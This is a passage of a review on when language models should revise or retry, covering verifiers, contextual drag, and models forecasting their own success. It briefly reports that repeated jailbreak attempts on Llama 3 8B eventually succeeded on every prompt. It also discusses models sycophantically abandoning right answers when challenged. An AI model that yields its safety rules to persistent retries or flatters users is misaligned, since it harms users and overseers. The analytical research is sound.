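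Stav and colleagues also looked at 23 kinds of question in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Two language models rated how much reasoning each kind needed and how easy its answers were to check. The gain from revision, averaged across models, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. Revision lowered scores by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which were rated low on both, and raised them by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, which need a lot of reasoning. A developer could use such ratings to roughly predict which kinds of question revision will help with, but they were less reliable for individual models than for the average across models. The ratings also can't identify which individual answers are worth revising, because they apply to whole kinds of question.

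The study didn't compare revision with a fresh attempt, and only its second SAT prompt told the models to check each clause in turn. Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions or more reasoning, the problem Huang and colleagues had found in Self-Refine. The low harm rates on SAT are harder to explain that way. Mistral Large solved only 35% of the formulas at first, so starting over would probably have spoiled far more than 6% of its right answers.

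When no answer is clearly right, the same procedure can lead a model to make pointless changes. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Choosing the best step and reasoning for longer

Scoring can also create an apparent gain. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, trained a small vision-language model to find objects in images from descriptions such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". The model drew a box, then twice looked at its latest box on the image and corrected it. A box counted as right if it overlapped the true one enough. The untrained model was right 79.6% of the time with a single box, and the trained model reached 82.0% over its three boxes.

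This gain of 2.4 points came from an evaluation that kept, for each image, whichever of the three boxes was closest to the true one. The result could never be worse than the first box alone, because the first box was always a candidate. This method can't be used in practice, where the true box is unknown. When Tripathy and Krishnan always took the last box instead, accuracy was 64.0%, or 73.9% after further training with reinforcement learning. The first box was right about 79% of the time with or without that training, and none of the practical stopping rules they tried did better than keeping it. An earlier version of their paper had reported the 2.4-point gain as a success.

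They also asked the model whether each box was correct and kept the one it was most confident about. This gave 72.3% and 76.2%, still below the first box. The model's confidence correlated only weakly with the box's quality (about 0.22). The model also made little use of correct boxes. When the experimenters drew the true box on the image, the model corrected 14 to 18% of its initial misses, compared with 11 to 13% when they drew its own box. These results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, so larger ones may do better.

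The length of the reply can matter as much as the scoring. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, studied what happens when a user challenges an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The challenge is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it carries no information about the answer and acts as a prompt to revise, though researchers usually treat a model that gives in as *sycophantic*, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear.

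On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) when replying to the challenge. It fixed 12% of its wrong answers, spoiled 8% of its right ones and lost 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43%, spoiled 14% and gained 5.7 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the harm rate was 3.6% at both lengths, while the recovery rate rose from 21% to 50%. The short limit therefore mainly lowered the recovery rate. Among the runs with long replies, only OLMo-2 7B lost accuracy. It dropped 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge, again within the margin of error, because its starting accuracy of 76.6% was above its break-even point of 74.2%.

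The gains in Lee's experiment may come from the extra reasoning rather than from seeing the first answer. The model gave its first answer as a single letter with no reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't test how well it would have done with 1,024 tokens from the start. The experiment does show that a revision test with a short reply limit can miss most of the benefit.

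Lee also tried to predict which right answers Qwen3-4B would abandon in a long reply. The model's initial confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80, and adding a probe of its internal activity raised the AUROC to 0.84. Using such signals to improve accuracy was harder. In tests without reasoning, Lee adjusted the model's internal activity to make it keep answers that a gate classified as right. The gates predicted correctness with AUROCs of up to 0.81 but raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while an oracle gate given the correct labels raised it by 6.9 points.

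### Training models to correct themselves

Most of these experiments used models not specifically trained to revise. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed that training could change the result, and why simple training fails. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the accuracy of their base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

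They first trained it on examples of its own successful repairs. The model learned to make changes but not when to make them, and its harm rate rose to 35%. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones cut the harm rate to 7%, but the recovery rate stayed at about 11%, for a gain of 1.8 points. When they added examples in which a right answer stayed the same, the model no longer turned any wrong answers into right ones or any right answers into wrong ones. As training on the fixed examples went on, the model also got better at correcting the mistakes in them and worse at correcting its own, because its own mistakes had changed.

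Their method, SCoRe, trains the model to revise its own current mistakes instead. The first stage rewards good second answers and penalizes first answers that drift from those of the original model. Without that penalty, the model could learn to write the best possible first answer and not revise it. The second stage rewards good answers on both attempts, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. Training requires the correct answers to assign rewards, but the finished model revises without them.

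Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Revision lowered the base model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by about 4.4, so most of the improvement came from removing the loss. The result was still notable for 2024, since earlier methods had barely broken even.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, can also correct themselves before giving a first answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, planted an error in it, and let them continue as if they had written the error themselves. The error misled most models, but DeepSeek-R1 recovered best, solving 89% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96% without the planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96%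 to 43%, and the small Command R7B from 88% to 11%.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than a model's own. In one case, Llama 3.3 caught a planted overtime rate of 1.5 where the problem gave 1.2, an error that can be found by rereading the question. An error that comes from the model's own misunderstanding may look just as convincing when the model rereads it. Catching errors can also depend on the style of the writing. QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, solved 66% of the GSM8K problems when it continued its own writing, but only 24% when a different model wrote the opening.

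If reasoning models can correct themselves, visible corrections might help predict which answers are right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label corrections and reasoning failures in 15,282 responses from 15 models, mostly to maths, logic or knowledge questions. Reasoning models corrected themselves in about 21 to 55% of responses, depending on the test, and comparable non-reasoning models did so in 3 to 15%. Among language-only models, responses with a correction were right 12.4 percentage points more often than those without. Among responses where GPT-4o had found a reasoning failure, the difference was 39 points.

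The overall figure is modest partly because a model that corrects itself has made an error as well as caught one, and both happen more often on hard questions. To hold difficulty constant, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 maths problems eight times. On the same problem, responses with a correction were right 27 percentage points more often in the model's reasoning version and 8 points more often in its ordinary version. This doesn't prove that the corrections caused the success, since a response that was already going well may have been more likely to include one.

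The signal also weakened in larger models. In a family of vision-language models, the accuracy advantage of responses with a correction shrank from 30 percentage points at 2 billion parameters to 6 points at 32 billion, although the largest reasoning model corrected itself in 61% of its responses. Expressions of doubt were an even worse guide. Reasoning models produced them far more often than ordinary models did, but across the language-only models, responses that contained them were correct 14 points less often than responses that didn't.

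## Starting again compared with revising a failed attempt

The main alternative to revision is a retry. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success and ten give 89%. This holds for a single task whose success rate is known. Usually, though, a developer knows only the average success rate over many tasks, and using that average overstates how much retries help. In an extreme case, an agent with a 20% average always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so retrying doesn't help at all.

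Real models fall between the extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a large set of recorded attempts at 128 competition maths problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time, so the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems. Using each problem's own solve rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Coding agents show a similar gap. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites an agent that fixed 33% of software issues in one attempt and 50% within five fresh attempts, compared with the 87% that the formula predicts for five.

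### Updating on failures

A Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies between tasks. Its average is a / (a + b), and its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so by Bayes' rule, seeing a failure multiplies the density by 1 − p. That turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + 1), and k failures turn it into Beta(a, b + k). The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the average of the new distribution:

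chance of success after k failures = a / (a + b + k)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the first attempt has a 20% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 10%, and after four it falls to 4%. Five attempts together have a 39% chance of at least one success, compared with 67% if each attempt had an independent 20% chance. As in repeated rounds of revision, the chance falls because the easier tasks drop out first.

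How fast the chance falls depends on how much p varies between tasks. With a = 20 and b = 80, the average is also 20%, but nearly all tasks have a p close to that, so four failures lower the chance only to 19%.

The same model explains how success grows over thousands of attempts. For large k, the share of tasks still unsolved shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, five attempts leave 61% of tasks unsolved, and it takes about 160 attempts to halve that share. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real data. On each maths problem, failures fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the retry formula predicts. Averaged over all problems, they fell much more slowly, as a power of k, because a small share of problems had a tiny p. Repeated attempts to trick Llama 3 8B into breaking its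 safety rules were an exception that supports this explanation. They eventually succeeded on every prompt, and failures fell faster than any power law because there was no group of very hard prompts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimated a and b from the numbers of successes and failures on each problem. They used 10,000 attempts spread over a whole dataset to predict success rates over many more attempts per problem than they had made, and their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. Their method assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same p. They note that this excludes self-reflection and code repair guided by test results.

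Switching to a second model doesn't remove the hard problems either. In Iyengar's data, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Splitting the attempts between them would have gained about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it actually gained 1.6. In SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, 26 of the 500 software issues were not solved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

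### Recognising a success

The retry formula counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to pick out the right one. A proof checker makes this easy because it accepts only valid proofs. Unit tests and AI judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and each retry adds another chance of accepting one.

Suppose a test suite accepts every right patch and 5% of wrong ones, and an agent keeps trying until a patch passes. If p is 20%, each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a right patch and a 4% chance (0.8 × 0.05) of producing a wrong one that passes. So 83% of accepted patches are right, and no number of retries can raise the success rate above that. Iyengar gives the general limit, where t is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong ones:

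limit = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

On a task with a p of 2%, the same test suite has a limit of only 29%.

A patch that passes after many failures is therefore less likely to be right than one that passes at once. With the Beta prior above and the same tests, a patch that passes on the first attempt is right 83% of the time. After four rejections, the chance that the next patch is right has fallen to 4%, and the chance that it is wrong but passes has risen to 4.8%, so a patch that passes on the fifth attempt is right only 45% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar effect. When human experts rechecked accepted maths answers for the paper, the answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts.

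In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether cheap models could match expensive ones by retrying until their code passed the tests. They used the original tests from two sets of programming exercises to decide when to accept a program, and much more thorough tests to check whether it was correct. Among accepted programs, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

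They also worked out the best number of attempts if a right program earns 1 point, an accepted wrong one loses a set number of points and computing is free. The best number was often below 10, and it could be zero if the penalty was large and the model weak. The Beta example gives a similar answer. If an accepted wrong patch loses as many points as a right one earns, a fourth attempt still slightly raises the expected score, since 51% of patches accepted at that point are right, but a fifth lowers it.

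Newer measurements show that strong models make mistakes that are harder to catch. In Iyengar's analysis, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' results because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, then at these rates about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

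Without tests, a model can choose among its answers by majority vote, but this fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. On the maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy with majority voting stayed near 43%, although 98% of the problems had at least one right answer among the many attempts. This is another example of the generation-verification gap.

More judges don't always help. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, another set of maths problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Asking for nine judgments instead of one changed the success rate there by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. It helped more on GPQA because most wrong answers there did not fool most of the judges.

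Verifiers can also reject correct answers. When a coding agent made only one attempt at each issue, letting an AI judge reject its patches lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so a judge this strict is useful only if the agent can try again.

### A failed attempt in view

The attempts discussed so far were independent of each other. Seeing an earlier failed attempt can change a model's chance of success. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task. Each model solved the problems from scratch, then again with a wrong solution in its context and an instruction to check that solution first. The table shows accuracy on a maths competition (HMMT 2025) and on GPQA. Cheng and colleagues did not run the commercial models on GPQA, because of the cost.

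| Model | HMMT, from scratch | HMMT, wrong draft in view | GPQA, from scratch | GPQA, wrong draft in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 16.9% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the maths, while the best commercial models lost little or nothing. Because every draft was wrong, accuracy with a draft in view is the rate at which models recover from an error. That rate may be different for a model's own errors, because the drafts came from a fixed group of three strong open models. The maths sets also had only 10 to 21 problems each.

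GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its latest answer, but steadily improved with majority voting over independent answers.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, to find out what the models took from the drafts. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, so they could compare two solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written with a wrong draft in view were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. Telling the model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the resemblance, and on most tasks it didn't restore accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than from scratch even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, while the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better.

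Two remedies partly worked. In the first, the model planned a strategy from scratch and then kept only the useful steps of the draft. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, still below the 47.0% it scored when answering from scratch, and at least doubled the computation required. The second remedy trained the model to start over whenever it found an error in the draft. This raised accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% on one maths test but by only 2 to 7 points on three others, and it made the model worse at using correct drafts.

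In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found a cruder form of copying in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). The models worked in a simulated office with tools such as a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan planted a faulty tool call and its error message, then measured how likely the model was to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

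Most of this effect came from the text of the call, not from a misreading of the error message. When a neutral note such as "Call recorded" replaced the error message, 83% of the effect remained. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't reduce it. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed about three quarters of the effect.

Deleting failed calls made repetition worse when one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carried out whole tasks. The share of its failed calls that exactly repeated earlier failures rose from 31% to 80%. The model always chose its most likely next word, so once deletion put it back in the same situation, it usually wrote the same call. Software that blocked exact repeats cut the share to 8%, but the model didn't solve more tasks. A retry therefore needs some source of variation, such as random sampling or a changed prompt.

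Less is known about how much seeing a failed attempt harms larger agents. One coding agent solved 76% of issues on the first attempt and 81% within three consecutive attempts, while the retry formula predicts 99%. Yang attributes the gap to this harm, but differences in difficulty between issues can also explain it. If success rates across issues follow a Beta distribution with a = 0.18 and b = 0.057, the share solved also rises from 76% to 81% in three attempts, without any harm from earlier failures. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), restarting coding agents with a fresh context changed how they failed but didn't raise their success rate.

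### When revision does better

The best evidence for revision comes from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), which trained the verifier. Qwen3-8B solved hard maths problems while a second copy, the verifier, accepted or rejected each solution and explained its objections. After a rejection, the first copy revised its solution, for up to 20 rounds. An untrained verifier soon stopped helping, because the scores it gave kept rising while accuracy stayed flat.

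A model finds errors more easily when it can see a correct solution, so they trained the verifier to give the feedback it would have given after seeing one. At test time, the verifier didn't see a solution. On problems that Qwen3-8B solved occasionally but less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one.

For two of the three versions of the model that wrote the solutions, revision did better than making the same number of fresh attempts and having the verifier pick one it accepted. The exception was a version trained only to get its first answer right, which had never learned to use feedback.

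Accuracy depended on the content of the feedback as well as the verdict. When the verdicts were always correct, adding the untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution seemed wrong. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points.

Wu and Raghunathan's results conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues partly because they tested different problems. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which strong open models had given both right and wrong answers, so a fresh attempt often had a good chance. Wu and Raghunathan chose problems that the model rarely or never solved. On these, the retry formula predicts little benefit from starting again, and good feedback can help more. Their revisions also came with an explanation of the error, whereas a model told only that its draft is wrong must still find the error itself.

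*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) shows in theory why finding the error matters so much. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each a choice between two options, one of which is right. A model that guesses every step needs about a million (2^20) fresh attempts on average. But if it learns after each failure which step went wrong first, it can correct that step, keep the steps before it, and succeed in at most 21 attempts.

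The general result allows for more options and for feedback that finds the first error only some of the time. The number of attempts still grows polynomially with the length of the solution rather than exponentially. If the feedback finds only errors in the second half, the advantage disappears, because a model that went wrong at step 2 can keep ruling out late steps without ever revising step 2. Feedback that approves a wrong step also does harm, because it makes that step more likely to be repeated.

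The theory assumes that a model becomes less likely to repeat a step once feedback has marked it as wrong. Gumaan's small models became more likely to repeat such steps, and GPT-OSS-20B often stayed close to drafts that had been identified as wrong. For such models, accurate feedback may not be enough unless the software also removes the failed text.

### Which failures suit which choice

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied where solutions go wrong and whether they could have gone differently. They split a small model's (1.5 billion parameters) reasoning on competition maths into segments and had Gemini 3 Pro label the invalid ones, with human checks. More than 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the reasoning. The model then usually continued at length with steps that made sense given the error.

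They next went back to the last valid segment before an error and had the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of failed solutions, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The model was able to solve these problems but had made an error, so another attempt has a real chance of succeeding. Continuing from the last valid step keeps the correct work, but that step has to be identified first. If it can't be, a full retry is simpler, and it discards little correct work when the error came early.

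Ordinary revision is poorly suited to an early error, because most of the draft follows from the mistake. Revision is more useful when the error comes late and the feedback identifies it, as when a long program fails a single test and the error message includes the faulty line number. In that case, starting again would discard a lot of correct work and risk introducing new errors when redoing it.

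In the remaining failures, no continuation from the last valid step succeeded. More continuations might have solved some of these tasks, and starting over with a different approach might have solved others, since a valid step can still be part of an approach that fails. But each failure lowers the Beta estimate of the chance that another identical attempt will succeed, and as failures accumulate, it becomes more important to distinguish a hard task from a run of bad luck.

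## How well models forecast their own success

A model that could accurately estimate its chances of success could help to tell a hard task from a run of bad luck. It can make this estimate before, during or after an attempt. Before an attempt, it has only the task description and perhaps the files it will work on, so every attempt at the task gets the same forecast, apart from random variation. During an attempt, it can also use the steps taken so far, including error messages and dead ends. Afterwards, it can inspect the finished answer. Later forecasts use more information, but in the main experiments they were often no more accurate than earlier ones.

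### Forecasts before an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks in a single attempt. The prompt told the models not to solve the task yet, and warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very costly mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately from making the forecasts. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

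Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could rank the tasks by how likely they were to succeed better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

In a second experiment, the models could learn from failure. Each received a series of nine coding contracts, which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see its earlier contracts and their results. The models were told that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. Half of the tasks across the 512 series were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even.

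By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its estimates of its chances of success had fallen only a little, but it was risk-averse, so this small drop made it decline many more contracts. It had not become better at ranking tasks. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor results came mainly from overestimating their chances.

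A perfect score in this experiment would not have required self-knowledge, because Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. General information about which tasks are hard for language models would have been enough to make every decision correctly.

Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested forecasts on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but in 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 solved it 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was closer on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded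 once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2 predicted 96% on that task and succeeded 29 times.

### Forecasts during and after an attempt

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. The models estimated their chance of success after every call and again after submitting. Only four of the ten ranked tasks significantly better after submission than after the first call, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task.

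The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on issues they went on to solve, so at first they got better at ranking those issues above the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the issues they went on to fail, and in the later steps their ranking was worse than at the start. Several of them recovered when they reviewed their submitted work. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models forecast no better than the others.

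Kaddour and colleagues had separate copies of the model forecast success on 100 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that often requires changes to several files. One copy made its forecast before the attempt and could read the code but not run it. Other copies followed the work and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The table shows the average forecast before and after the attempt, with the AUROC in brackets.

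| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | Ordinary review | Bug-hunting review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Gemini 3 Pro's reviewer predicted 77% success when only 22% of the patches worked. The model's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so there was almost no variation to rank the tasks by. For all three models, the forecast made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than the ordinary review of the patch. These differences could be due to chance because there were only 100 tasks, but they provide no evidence that seeing the patch helped.

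A plausible patch may mislead a reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the attempt, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting and couldn't look it up. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Forecasts made during the work fell as it went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones, so a rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that went on to succeed. In the Sonnet models studied by Barkan and colleagues, confidence had risen instead. The two studies used different models and different set-ups. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own work, while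 Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on the question asked as well as on the work.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about the same amount on working and broken patches (11 and 12 points), so the prompt reduced its general optimism but did little to help it tell them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This improved both models' ranking of the patches, although neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch that failed an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after following the data further through the program and finding that the output would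 still omit the new field.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

A forecast can have a high AUROC without containing any information about a particular attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software issues that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignored what the agent did and gave every run the failure rate of its issue, 10% or 90%, would have a high AUROC, but it could not distinguish failed runs from successful runs on the same issue.

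The ten successful and ten failed runs form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy issue and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly. In the other 18, both runs are on the same issue, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though the predictor can't distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same issue.

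In general, the usual AUROC, which pools runs of many tasks, is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task twice. This share is 18% in the example but at most 0.07% in the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. In those datasets, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would therefore add less than 0.0004 to the pooled figure.

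Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the same formula for reasoning models and notes that w is zero if each problem has only one attempt. Both self-forecasting studies used one attempt per coding task, so their AUROCs measure how well a model ranks tasks but can't show whether it recognises a bad run.

To measure that, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public records of agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The table shows results for 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models. The first two predictors use no information from the run, so their within-task AUROC is 0.5 by definition. The others learned from features such as error messages, repeated actions and the text of the agent's first few turns.

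| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate on the same task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and name of the repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The failure rate comes from other attempts at the task, so a developer would not have it for a new task. Its high score shows that task difficulty alone can predict outcomes well. The runs themselves also contained some information about their outcomes, and more in later turns. But for an agent using a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.5 (chance level) even after 20 turns. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so the failures of strong agents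 may be harder to spot.

Published predictors had the same weakness. One released system, predicting before the agent had done anything, reached an AUROC of 0.72 with all tasks pooled but exactly 0.5, which is chance, within a task. Bulut reconstructed a probe that reads a reasoning model's internal activity after its first four tokens, and it scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within a problem.

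The choice of checkpoint can also inflate a score. One predictor scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through the runs, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn, with a similar amount of the run available. Locating the quarter point requires the run's full length, which is unknown while the run is in progress. The mid-run checkpoints that Kaddour and colleagues used have the same problem.

Shi and Assunção found that predictors also detect which model is weak. Their data covered 3,492 runs in which seven recent models each attempted the same 500 issues once. Scoring each issue's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that failed it gave a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of the run reached only 0.62 to 0.63.

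Shi and Assunção compared different models' runs on the same issue, so that difficulty could not help the predictors, which still scored about 0.6. A score based only on each model's overall failure rate reached 0.72, so the predictors' 0.6 need not reflect information about the run itself. In pairs where the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, the predictors scored about 0.42, worse than guessing, whereas a predictor that recognised bad runs should have beaten chance. Adding the predictors' scores to issue difficulty and model ability barely changed the pooled AUROC.

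These were trained predictors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a similar test to an agent's own stated confidence, which a 7-billion-parameter model gave at every step of the text game AlfWorld. Over the first three steps, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 for ranking tasks but only 0.61 for ranking attempts at the same task. Training the agent to forecast its success mainly helped it recognise hard tasks sooner, although the same training in another text game, TextWorld, also improved its early ranking of attempts at the same task.

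A predictor that recognises difficulty mostly flags runs on hard issues, where a retry is least likely to help, and misses the bad runs on easy issues, as in Shi and Assunção's hypothetical example.

Many failures seem to come from bad runs, so retrying could fix them. In repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, and 53% to issue difficulty. But current predictors are poor at identifying which failures a retry would fix. Shi and Assunção cite a system that restarted runs when its predictor flagged a problem and gained only 0.2 percentage points.

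Forecasts of difficulty can still help decide where to spend computing time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of 2 million tokens. A policy that took the tasks in turn solved 53 of 500, while one that used another model's success rates and each task's token use solved 162. Stopping runs early would have helped only if a monitor had reached a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

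If a test has shown that an attempt failed, a difficulty forecast can also help a developer choose which tasks to retry. The best candidates are the tasks with the highest forecast chance of success, because failures on them are more likely to be due to chance. Without such a test, a low forecast mostly identifies tasks that the model is likely to fail again.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

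If a model's forecasts of its own success mostly reflect how hard a task is, another model might forecast that success equally well. A model has *privileged self-access* if it has information about itself that others lack. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses the standard that, to show this, a model has to predict itself better than another model can with the same outside information.

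Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions with their measured behaviour on nine tests. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a right answer when a user objects. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

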